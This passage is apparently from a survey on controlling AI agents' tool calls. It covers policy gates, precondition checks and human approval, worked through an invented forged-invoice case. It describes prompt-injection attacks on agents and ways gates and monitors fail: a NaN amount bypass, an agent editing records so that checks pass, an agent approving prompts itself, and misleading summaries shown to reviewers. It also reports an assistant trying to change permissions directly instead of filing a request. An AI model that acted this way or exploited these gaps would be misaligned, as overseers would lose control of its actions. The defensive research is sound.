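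Bhattarai and Vu argue that nothing weaker than a deterministic gate counts as security, because an attack that succeeds only 5% of the time needs to succeed only once to steal a password. That is a fair objection to relying on classifiers alone, but a faulty rule in a deterministic gate fails every time it applies. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that writing σ is difficult, and they recommend conservative rules that will sometimes block legitimate work. They set targets of less than 5% wrongly blocked actions and less than a 10% loss in completed tasks, but they report no measurements, so the effect of such rules on legitimate work remains unknown.

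### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) measured how rules affect an agent's work in *Progent*. A Progent rule allows or forbids a named tool when its arguments meet stated conditions, such as not exceeding a maximum amount, being on a list or matching a text pattern. Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule.

Each rule can also specify a fallback for blocked calls. The software can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message to the model. By default, Progent returns a message that gives the reason for the block and suggests trying other tools or arguments, so the agent can continue the task. Asking the user would be the wrong fallback for payments above €5,000, because the user is the clerk and company policy requires someone else to approve them.

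Rules that suit every task would have to be very loose, so Progent has a language model write a new policy for each task. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the policy has no rule that allows sending email, so the gate blocks the attempt.

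The risk is that the planted instruction could also persuade the policy-writing model to add such a rule. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one before using it. Let A(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing that the old policy blocked. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checks this exactly by looking for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. Progent applies a narrowing automatically and sends anything else for approval. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow unless the approver agrees, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for Task Shield, only 6% of updates needed approval.

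Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and handwritten rules stopped these attacks. These tests used GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model that already resisted most attacks, Progent reduced the success rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

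However, the experimenters had the system approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the headline figures do not measure monotonic confinement. The reduction came from the policies the model wrote, with no help from the solver. The initial policy alone, written before the agent had read anything an attacker could influence, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero.

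Shi and colleagues also excluded two travel tasks in which the attacker steers the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. They consider such attacks unrealistic as tests of prompt injection, because someone who controls the information can change it directly, and even a person could not detect the change. More generally, Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs, and the forged Northwind invoice may be one of these.

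A company can add its own fixed policies, which the gate checks first. In the published procedure, the gate checks the policy written for the task only if no company rule matches. A company rule that forbids payments above €5,000 therefore holds whatever the model later writes in the task's policy. But if a company rule allowed payments up to €5,000, the gate would approve them without checking the task's policy, so that policy could not restrict those payments to Northwind. The task's policy can also allow calls that no company rule mentions, although the paper claims that the combination never permits more than the company's policy does. A company that wants the user's request to narrow its policy and never widen it should write its limits as prohibitions.

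### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A rule that covers only the current call cannot account for earlier ones. Under the payment rules above, an agent could pay Northwind €4,800 ten times without a second approver, because each payment is below the limit.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language in which each permission has a quota, which is one use unless the application sets a different number. Every action must satisfy two separate lists, one for the user's permissions and one for the application's own upper limit. The code that checks calls is written in Lean, a programming language that lets programmers write computer-checked proofs about their code.

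In the main example, an agent must send the public parts of a confidential report to Alice, once. The policy requires the text to come from a tool that removes the private fields, and the address to come from a designated directory rather than from any document that contains one. The gate uses up the permission before it calls the mail tool, so even a failed attempt counts as the one send. This is the cautious choice for a payment, because after a lost connection the agent may not know whether the money has moved.

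Counting how often each permission is used makes policies harder to change safely, because broadening one permission can block a legitimate action and allow a wrong one. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B and the next allows a single deletion of file A. An administrator broadens the first to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the gate counts this against the first permission that fits, which is now the one needed for B. The agent can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

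Agenra can check whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. On 51 revisions that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that did and none of the 30 that did not. They warn that these revisions are not a representative sample. Certification does not show that a revision is safe. For example, doubling the quota for sending the report preserves every old sequence but also lets the agent send the report twice.

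The proofs assume that the Python code that translates policies and passes on calls is correct, that the tools do only what they declare, and that the directory holds Alice's real address. They also cover only the rules that someone has written. When Shivakumar and colleagues left out the requirement about where the text comes from, the agent could send Alice any public text. Even with the requirement restored, an attacker's document could meet it by going through the same cleaning tool, and preventing that took another rule.

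Other policy languages handle history differently. Dogwood, an experimental interpreter cited in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), adds conditions on past events to Cedar-style rules. *Sapien* (2026) defines which sequences of tool calls may occur but leaves some conditions to a language model, so it loses some of the certainty that makes rules attractive.

### Who writes the rules

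Someone has to anticipate what the rules must cover for every tool and every kind of task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, which people often fail to write. The paper also discusses Conseca, a system whose designers argue that any fixed set of rules will be too strict in some situations and too loose in others.

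Having a model draft the rules is an obvious way to save labour. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written company policies into Cedar. A conventional program then checks the drafts for syntax errors, references to things that do not exist, and contradictions. These checks are useful, but they can miss a limit of €50,000 that should be €5,000, because either rule is consistent and only someone who knows the company's policy can tell which is right.

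Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, would forbid using a model's output in any part of a policy, even in drafts prepared in advance, because whatever corrupts the proposed call could also corrupt the rule used to judge it. This argument is strong when a model writes rules after reading untrusted content, but much weaker when it drafts them only from trusted documents and a person reads the draft before it takes effect. The main remaining danger is then a compromised model combined with a careless reviewer. Progent's initial policies fall between these two cases because the model has seen only the user's request, but nobody reviewed the policies in most of the tests.

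Policy updates during a task are the hardest case, because the model needs to read new information to write a useful rule. Villa and colleagues warn that a planted instruction could lead Progent's model to relax its own restrictions. Their warning applies to an earlier version. The solver now blocks such a change unless it is approved. Progent also has the model decide whether an update might be needed before the model sees the tool's result.

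But narrowing a policy can also help an attacker. Shi and colleagues treat narrowing as safe because it only removes permissions. Suppose Progent's initial policy for the clerk's request allows a payment of up to €5,000 to Northwind, at any account. After the agent reads the invoice, the model could restrict the rule to the account ending 7731, much as it restricted Slack posts to the user's own name. The new policy allows fewer payments, so Progent would adopt it without anyone's approval. The gate would then allow the fraudulent payment and block the correct one.

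Conseca avoids this by generating its policy only from trusted context. Villa and colleagues object that Conseca checks each action separately, so an attacker who controls the agent could still split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. Stateful rules like Agenra's partly address this, but they block only the sequences that someone thought to forbid.

### Frameworks that check only the tool

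Even good rules have no effect unless the software checks actions against them. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three widely available toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company's services. The audit examined specific versions of the code to determine whether anything checks the actual values in a model's tool call before the call runs, and refuses the call if the check fails.

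None of the three did this by default. They control which tools an agent has, which the paper calls capability gating, though "capability" here does not mean Hardy's unforgeable tokens. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model names and run it with the values the model supplies. They may check that an account number is text, but not that the money should go to that account. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the available operations and the access key's permissions. Within those limits, it passes on the model's choice of amount and customer. The audit establishes only what the public code does by default, since developers can add their own checks and the audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers.

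In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. With the default settings, the call reached a simulated payment system. Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on a list that the operator had approved. ScopeGate checks in turn that the policy covers the tool, that restricted arguments have approved values, that the amount is within a ceiling, and that the call carries a key that prevents accidental repetition. It denies any call that fails a check or causes an error.

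ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again. The author wrote both the gate and the tests, and tried only ten harmless calls, too few to show how much legitimate work the gate would block.

The tests did find a bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate. That version refused amounts above the ceiling but let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because NaN is not greater than any number. The payment rules written out earlier have the same form, so they would have the same bug in any language that accepts NaN as an amount. ScopeGate now requires an amount to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

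ScopeGate's published procedure also doesn't check who is making a request. If a single policy for all staff covered the personnel database, the procedure would let the employee in the salary example see everyone's pay. To prevent this, an operator would have to load a separate policy for each user or add a check of the requester's identity.

### What policy settles in the Northwind case

The company's policy establishes that this clerk may pay this supplier this amount, as it was written to do. If the agent misread the amount as €8,400, the gate would hold the payment until a second approver agreed. It would reject a payment to an unregistered firm outright.

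None of this protects the company from the forged invoice. The rules check the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, and the fraudulent payment has the right name and an acceptable amount. Even an engine that applied the rules perfectly, with a machine-checked proof of every step, would allow a transfer to either the account ending 7731 or the one ending 2046.

The company could add a list of approved accounts, as ScopeGate's operator did, but the list would block legitimate payments whenever a supplier changed banks and nobody had updated it. A better rule would refer to the supplier's record directly:

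```
when { context.account == resource.registeredAccount }
```

This condition would stop the fraud as long as the gate reads the registered account from the company's own records and those records are correct.

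## Verified records and system state as the source of authority

The condition that would stop the forged invoice compares two account numbers. Policy requires the comparison, but the result depends on verified state, here the account ending in 2046 listed in the supplier register.

The case for relying on verified state is that many harmful actions rest on a false premise, which a lookup can expose no matter who believes it. Somebody may have forged the invoice, the model may have misread a genuine one, or the clerk may have copied 7731 from the email into the request in good faith. In all three cases, the proposed account differs from the one in the register, so the gate can stop the payment by comparing the two, without having to detect an attack or work out what anyone meant.

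### Preconditions

A precondition is a statement that must be true before an action runs. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, formalize the check for programming agents, and the same form works for payments. Let *a* be the candidate action and *s* the current state of the system. Let φ(*a*) be the set of preconditions of *a*, and let ψ(*p*, *s*) be a lookup that returns true or false for precondition *p*. The failed preconditions are

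H(*a*, *s*) = { *p* ∈ φ(*a*) : ψ(*p*, *s*) = false },

and the gate allows the action only if this set is empty.

In the Northwind case, the proposed action *a* is a transfer of €4,800 to the account ending 7731. One precondition is that the destination matches Northwind's registered account. Trusted code looks up the registered account, which ends in 2046, so the precondition is false and the gate blocks the transfer.

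Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, give an example from retail. An agent looks up order 4821, checks the return policy and proposes a refund of 127. A monitor blocks the call because a refund requires the return status to be "received" and the recorded status is "not_shipped", even though the order number is valid and the amount is plausible. The agent then asks for confirmation of the return. Barke and Murali argue that a customer's request alone should never be enough for a refund, and that the order must also exist, the item must be eligible and the amount must be right. Their essay proposes this design without measuring how well it works.

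Both examples depend on somebody having written the precondition. Without it, a payment system can refund goods that are still in the customer's house, and a bank can pay the account ending 7731. The owner's policy sets which facts must be true before the agent acts, and the records show whether they are. Barke and Murali point out that an agent may be unable to check those facts, for example when it has instructions to issue refunds but no tool that shows whether a return has arrived.

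The record also has to be evidence of the right fact. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that control physical devices, notes that a device may acknowledge a command without carrying it out, and that a command may work even though the reply is lost. The system therefore specifies what evidence would show that each operation took effect. For the refund, a warehouse scan would show that the parcel had arrived, but a message that the return request succeeded would not.

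### Checking every write

In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested a single precondition, that an agent verify the customer's identity before making a write (a call that changes something). They measured how often agents violated it in τ-Knowledge, a benchmark of 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with another language model playing the customer. The benchmark's designers attributed about 4% of failures in their own tests to agents that acted on a customer's claim without checking it.

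The experiment compared three agents, all using DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the necessary bank documents already in the prompt. The baseline agent had all the tools and no gate. The second followed a fixed sequence of phases, including verification, planning and execution. The third, PreconditionGateAgent, was the baseline plus one rule. If the agent proposed a write before a successful call to the `log_verification` tool, the software intercepted the write and told the agent to verify the customer first.

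| Agent | Tasks evaluated | Tasks with a write before verification | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93 | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| Phases | 90 | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| PreconditionGateAgent | 96 | 0.0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |

PreconditionGateAgent made 467 write calls, and none ran before verification. The software intercepts every early write, so this result mainly confirms that the gate worked as intended. It is more informative that the gate did not reduce task success. The difference between 0.490 and 0.462 is not statistically significant, so it is not evidence of an improvement either. The gate more than doubled the cost, partly because some conversations became longer.

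The phased agent also had a check, but it ran only when the conversation entered the execution phase. If the agent had not verified the customer by then, the software sent it back to the verification phase. The software inferred the current phase from the state of the conversation, however, and could get it wrong. If the agent proposed a write while the software had it in an advisory or confirmation phase, the write went through unchecked. With a different model and a less reliable document search, the phased agent made early writes in six tasks where the baseline made none. PreconditionGateAgent checks the write itself, so it does not depend on identifying the phase. This is complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of checking every access.

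The drop in task success to 0.200 likely has causes besides the position of the check. The phased agent could use only some of its tools in each phase, and it often got stuck repeating failed calls. PreconditionGateAgent restricted only the writes and let the model choose its own route.

The experiment is small. Lim and colleagues ran each task once, and the baseline's 4.3% represents four tasks. Their gate results also come from a model that rarely made early writes. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, made them in 41.7% of tasks without a gate, so it would have been a harder test of whether an agent can finish its work despite frequent blocks. The agent itself calls `log_verification`, so the gate protects customers only as well as that tool checks their identity.

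### What a customer can establish by saying so

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives a rule for which of a customer's statements an agent may act on. The agent may rely on claims about facts and eligibility only when a tool result confirms them, but it can take the customer's choices and consent from their messages. If a passenger writes that she wants to cancel a flight and that her fare is refundable, the agent can accept the first statement but must check the second against the booking record.

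Their system, PolicyGuide, applies this rule as part of a larger procedure. It converts a company's written policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for moving on. Before the agent answers a user's message, a second language model works through the graph from the last recorded position, stops at the first step whose condition is not met, and tells the agent what to do next. If the agent calls a tool to change a record too early, the software removes the call and the second model explains what is missing.

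Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide with GPT 5.4 on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all four attempts. PolicyGuide raised the average success rate from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the policy prescribes long sequences of diagnostic steps and the rate rose from 0.193 to 0.614. The increase in retail, from 0.596 to 0.614, was not statistically significant.

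They also ran 20 airline tasks in which a persuasive customer made false claims about eligibility to obtain a forbidden change. This is closer to a test of the rule itself. With four attempts per task, the attacks succeeded in 20.0% of trials against the unguarded agent (16 of 80) and 8.7% with PolicyGuide (about 7 of 80). An earlier system by the same researchers, which checks the agent only when it tries to change a record, allowed 12.5%. The results are consistent with the rule helping, but PolicyGuide also added the graph, the stored progress and the advice before each reply, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

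PolicyGuide enforces its rule less firmly than PreconditionGateAgent enforces identity verification. It uses a second language model to check whether a tool result confirms a fact, and that check can be wrong. After the software removes one premature change, it stops intercepting until the user's next message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately retries will succeed. If the second model fails with an error, the agent continues without it. Kang and colleagues describe this mode as advisory. Where a fact has its own database field, as a return status does, ordinary code could apply the same rule to every attempt.

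### Assumptions about files and commands

Shan and colleagues studied 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent and found that 43.9% contained at least one call based on a false assumption about the agent's environment. For example, the agent might try to open a file that did not exist or import a function that a package did not contain. More than 85% of these errors concerned files or the contents of Python packages, both of which a program can look up.

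Before a command runs, StateMirror extracts its assumptions and checks them against the current files and installed packages, without using a language model. On 2,508 commands labelled by experts, 94.0% of its warnings were correct and it caught 72.2% of the faulty commands, with a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds. When Shan and colleagues flagged every extracted assumption without checking it, they got false alarms on 995 of the 1,107 valid commands, compared with 64 for the full system, so the accuracy depends heavily on the check.

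In 79 live tasks that involved fixing bugs in Python programs, blocking faulty commands reduced the agent's running time by 15.8% and its use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 tasks with or without the blocking. The benefit was less wasted work, which is expected because most faulty commands would have failed with an error message anyway.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) focuses on a more dangerous error, where an action appears to succeed but changes the wrong thing. Suppose an agent decides to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, and somebody then inserts a line near the top. The edit still runs, but it overwrites the wrong lines. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line caused edits by line number to corrupt 99.1% of files without any error. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced and required an exact match never corrupted files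 silently, because they failed visibly when the quoted code was missing.

The quoted code is a precondition included in the edit. Similarly, a payment order is easier to check when it names the supplier as well as the account number, because a gate can compare the two.

Althoubi also built an edit tool that accepts inexact matches but rejects ambiguous ones. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits after the file had changed, compared with 98% for a more permissive method. For shell commands, a separate checker caught 95.8% of invalid commands across 482 tools and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The false alarm rate fell to 7.0% when the checker abstained on an ambiguous type of option. Althoubi constructed the errors for these tests, so the rates may not match those for agents' actual mistakes.

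When a lookup is inconclusive, StateMirror lets the command run. That is sensible when a wrong guess usually produces only an error message, but a payment gate that cannot reach the supplier register should hold the payment.

### True premises without permission

A command to delete a folder can have correct syntax, valid options and an existing target even if nobody wanted the folder deleted. Althoubi acknowledges that the checks establish whether an action can run as written, not whether it is the right action. The payment of Northwind's November invoice has the same defect, because nobody asked for it. Once the warehouse has received a return, the store could issue a refund, but the customer may want a replacement. Kang and colleagues' rule allows for this by taking choices from the user's messages.

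A database can also record permission. If the purchasing system contains an approved order for the October printing, a lookup shows that somebody authorized the expense. The record is useful evidence, but the authority comes from the person who approved the order. The record would be worthless if the agent could create approved orders itself.

An agent may be able to make a failed precondition true. In one of the StateMirror runs, the software blocked a test script because it referred to a package that did not exist. The agent created the missing definitions and continued, which was the right response for a programmer. But an agent that could edit the supplier register could resolve the mismatch between 7731 and 2046 by changing the register to 7731, and the payment would then pass the check. A gate should therefore rely only on records that the agent has no permission to change.

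### Text from an outsider in a trusted tool's result

A tool can work correctly and still return false information. When the agent searches the clerk's mailbox, the mail server returns the forged invoice exactly as it arrived. The search result establishes that the company received an email containing the number 7731, but not that Northwind uses that account. If the agent followed Kang and colleagues' rule literally, it would accept the number because it came from a tool result. The false claims in their attack test came from the customer's messages, so the test does not show how PolicyGuide would handle false text inside a tool result.

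The rule therefore has to specify which source can establish which fact. Barke and Murali propose that a monitor record where every fact came from, when the agent observed it, and whether later events have undermined it. A gate could then accept a supplier's account number from the register and reject one from the mailbox, much as Agenra accepts Alice's address only from a designated directory. The time of observation matters because facts go out of date. An agent that checked somebody's calendar early in a conversation should check it again before booking a meeting, though the calendar can still change between the check and the booking.

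The gate also has to look up the right record. Suppose the register contains another supplier, Northwind Print Services, whose account does end in 7731. If the model names that firm in its proposal, the account will match the record and the precondition will hold, even though the clerk asked to pay Northwind Printing. The gate must compare the supplier's name or number with the request before it relies on the account in that record.

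### A register altered by a forged letter

In a version of the invented case with one detail changed, the company receives a letter on Northwind's letterhead the day before the invoice arrives, announcing a new bank account ending 7731. The same person forged the letter and the invoice, but an employee in the accounts department believes the letter and updates the register.

The clerk again asks the agent to pay the October invoice, and the model again proposes paying €4,800 to the account ending 7731. Trusted code finds the same account in the register, so the precondition holds. The amount is also below €5,000, so the gate allows the payment. Every component works as its designers intended, but the company pays a thief because the register lists the thief's account.

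The invoice and the register now agree, but both account numbers came from the forger, so the match is not independent evidence. Reading the register again just before the payment would not help. A copy from the previous week would have stopped the fraud, but it would also have blocked payments to every supplier that had really changed banks since then.

The account numbers alone therefore cannot tell the gate whether an entry is sound:

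| Account in register | Account on invoice | What happened | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2046 | 7731 | Somebody forged the invoice | Blocks a fraudulent payment |
| 2046 | 7731 | Northwind changed banks and nobody updated the register | Delays a legitimate payment |
| 7731 | 7731 | Northwind changed banks and an employee confirmed it | Allows a legitimate payment |
| 7731 | 7731 | An employee relied on a forged letter | Allows a fraudulent payment |

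When the register contains 2046, blocking is reasonable whether or not the invoice is genuine, because the company can investigate and pay a few days later. When it contains 7731, the gate needs to know how the number got there. The company could add a confirmation field to each supplier's record, and have the software clear it whenever the account number changes. An employee could set it only after telephoning the supplier on a number that the company had before the letter arrived. The payment rule would then require both conditions:

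```
when {
    context.account == resource.registeredAccount &&
    resource.accountConfirmed
}
```

In the altered case, the account number matches but the confirmation is missing, so the payment waits. The rule can still fail if the employee calls the telephone number printed on the forged letter, or sets the confirmation field without calling anyone. The register contains only what the company has accepted about Northwind, so it cannot establish whether Northwind really changed banks. Improving the code that checks payments against the register will not fix a careless process for changing the register.

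### Controlled fields and free text

Suppose the supplier's record also has a notes box, and an employee has left the account field at 2046 but pasted two sentences from the forger's letter into the notes: "Our account now ends in 7731. Please use it for October." The agent retrieves the note from the company's own database with the same tool and credentials it uses for the account field. The note is still untrusted content, because an outsider wrote it and nobody at the company has vouched for it.

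The account field deserves more trust if only a few employees can change it, they have to follow a set procedure, and the system records who made each change and when, so that someone is answerable for the number. Few companies would apply such controls to a notes box, which is there for staff to record whatever they hear. A policy should therefore specify which fields are authoritative for which facts, instead of trusting the whole database.

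A strict format does not make a field trustworthy. If suppliers could edit their bank details through a website, anyone with Northwind's password could change its account number, and a number ending in 7731 would be correctly formatted whoever entered it. The return status in the refund example has the same weakness if a customer can set it to "received" by clicking a button, but not if it changes only when a warehouse worker scans the parcel.

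The gate's own code should fetch the account field directly. If a model reads the whole supplier record and reports the account number, the sentence in the notes may influence its answer, and the gate receives model output instead of verified state.

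## An independent approver as the source of authority

If a forged letter has already changed the supplier register, the clerk's request, company policy and the register all allow a payment to the account ending 7731. Somebody could still prevent the loss by phoning Northwind before the money leaves. An approver can learn facts that aren't in the company's systems, and can refuse for a reason nobody thought to write into a rule.

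Independent approval matters most for serious or irreversible actions. A programmer can often restore a deleted file, but a company may never recover money sent to a thief, so a short delay is worthwhile. The company wants approval from someone who has the authority to decide and whom the forged email has not influenced. The forger then has to deceive two parties that rely on different information, and the company knows who is accountable for the decision.

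Many organizations are nevertheless removing human approval for some actions. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. How much they lose by doing so depends on how well the approvals worked.

### Users, colleagues and owners

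The simplest approver is the user. Before a payment, the software shows the clerk the payee, amount and account, and asks the clerk to confirm them. This can catch an agent's mistake, such as reading €4,800 as €8,400. But the clerk made the original request in the same session, so confirming the payment makes that request more exact without adding anyone else's authority. A clerk who believes the forged invoice will confirm the payment to the account ending 7731.

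Separation of duties divides a sensitive task between people so that none of them can complete it alone. The company's rule for payments above €5,000 is an example. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar arrangement for computer systems, a lock that requires two separately held keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The benefit depends on the two people having separate information. If the clerk and the second approver both read the same agent's account of the invoice, one forged email can mislead them both.

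Whoever is responsible for data is usually the person entitled to approve access to it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes testing an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent tried to change the permissions directly instead of filing a request.

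Vuppala's remedy limits the agent to filing a request. A designated approver decides, and a separate service grants access using a credential that the agent never receives. The service reads the approved account, dashboard and access level from the workflow's record, not from the agent. This is a practitioner's proposal, and Vuppala gives no measurements of how well it works.

### Banks, merchants and signed mandates

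Outside institutions can act as approvers too. For example, a payment company can refuse to move money until it has proof that the customer agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, specifies such proof for purchases by shopping agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

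The proof is a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorized. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the means of payment, and goes to the companies that handle the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps of a purchase when the user is present:

1. The agent assembles an order with the merchant, which signs it. The signature fixes the items and the price.
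2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, which displays them to the user. This component must run on ordinary code, with no language model.
3. The user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates with the user's key.
4. The credential provider, which may be a digital wallet company, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches its order, and the payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.

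A user who will be absent instead signs "open" mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the signatures and the limits that apply to them. The limits can specify merchants, items, payees, payment instruments, a range of amounts, a total budget, how often the agent may pay, and dates.

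In an example from AP2's documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can enforce the price, but AP2 has no built-in limit for closeness to a stage, so by default the agent decides which seats are close enough. The mandate could instead list acceptable tickets by their identifiers if the agent knew them in advance. Developers can also define new kinds of limit, but each one needs an exact procedure for evaluating it. A merchant that doubts whether an order fits can make the user come back and confirm it.

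The Verifiable Intent standard works similarly. The draft described in Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) uses up to three layers of signed credentials, and each layer names the key that must sign the next:

| Layer | Who signs | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity and the key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2, user present | The user's device | The final order and payment | About 15 minutes |
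| 2, user absent | The user's device | The user's limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent only | The agent | The final payment, for the payment network, and the final order, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant at the time of purchase. The product's name, brand, colour and size are for information only. If a user asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse, software can reject an order for $400 or one from another shop, but it cannot use the descriptive fields to reject a racket of the wrong size. Bhatia and Neuman note that the credential also includes the user's open-ended instructions, with no claim in the standard that cryptography enforces them.

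A planted instruction cannot make an institution's verification code accept a payment above the limit, so the institutions are independent in one useful respect. But they check the purchase against a mandate that the agent drafted. AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants, so the user has to notice any mistake in the draft. In *Beyond the Mandate*, an analysis of AP2 version 0.2, Aviv (2026) concludes that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if somebody has manipulated what came before the signing.

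The current version of AP2 does not cover the Northwind payment. It specifies a payee by an identifier, a name and sometimes a website, not by a bank account, and the documentation lists real-time bank transfers as future work. Even if a later version covered those transfers, a clerk who believed the forged invoice would sign a mandate for the account ending 7731, and the bank would correctly confirm that the clerk had signed it.

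### Three tests of independence

An approval adds a separate source of authority only if the approver sees facts the agent did not write, proves they are present with something the agent cannot produce, and has the right to approve.

Many approval prompts give the approver too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

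A summary written by the agent is easier to read than a command, but it is no more independent of the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that show harmless-looking summaries to reviewers, who tend to trust a machine's output. AP2 reduces this problem by having the merchant sign the order, so the agent cannot change the price before the user sees it. The user still needs another source to learn whether the merchant is honest.

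Proof of presence matters because an agent that can operate a computer could press "Approve" itself. Biometric Update's article points out that the record of approval would then be no evidence that a person approved. For risky requests, Vuppala recommends a passkey (a login key that a person unlocks on their own device) or a biometric check that can tell a live person from a recording. Verifiable Intent also requires a biometric step. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, describes this step as a cryptographic link between the person and the agent's purchase.

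The strength of this proof depends on who controls the signing key. AP2 permits the agent's vendor to hold the key and run the trusted surface. In that case, the vendor must keep the key out of the agent's reach, and merchants have to trust it to do so. Even a perfect fingerprint check shows only that a person was present, not that they read what they were approving.

The right to approve depends on the action. The clerk may approve a payment of €4,800 but not one of €5,200, however carefully the clerk reads the prompt. An employee who wants access to a dashboard cannot grant it to herself. An approver may also lose the right by moving to another department after receiving the request, so Vuppala's service checks that the approver still has authority over the dashboard before it grants access.

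### How often people stop a dangerous command

An approver can pass all three tests and still not pay attention. Anthropic measured attention in a study published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

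The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier, the second model that checks an agent's actions against the user's messages, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
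| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The study may exaggerate how careless people are with their own work. The environment was artificial, and the testers were working on the study's code, so a mistake wouldn't have hurt them. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, which it was about to give to more users. Using clearly dangerous commands probably helped the classifier. In the independent test with ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. The comparison with the testers also doesn't measure how much legitimate work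 the testers or the classifier would have blocked.

People were much more alert in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed an agent's actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 prompts in which the agent was overreaching and refused the rest, about 60%. The two experiments used different actions and prompts, so neither figure measures how vigilant people are in general. The gap between them suggests that vigilance depends heavily on the design of the task and the prompt.

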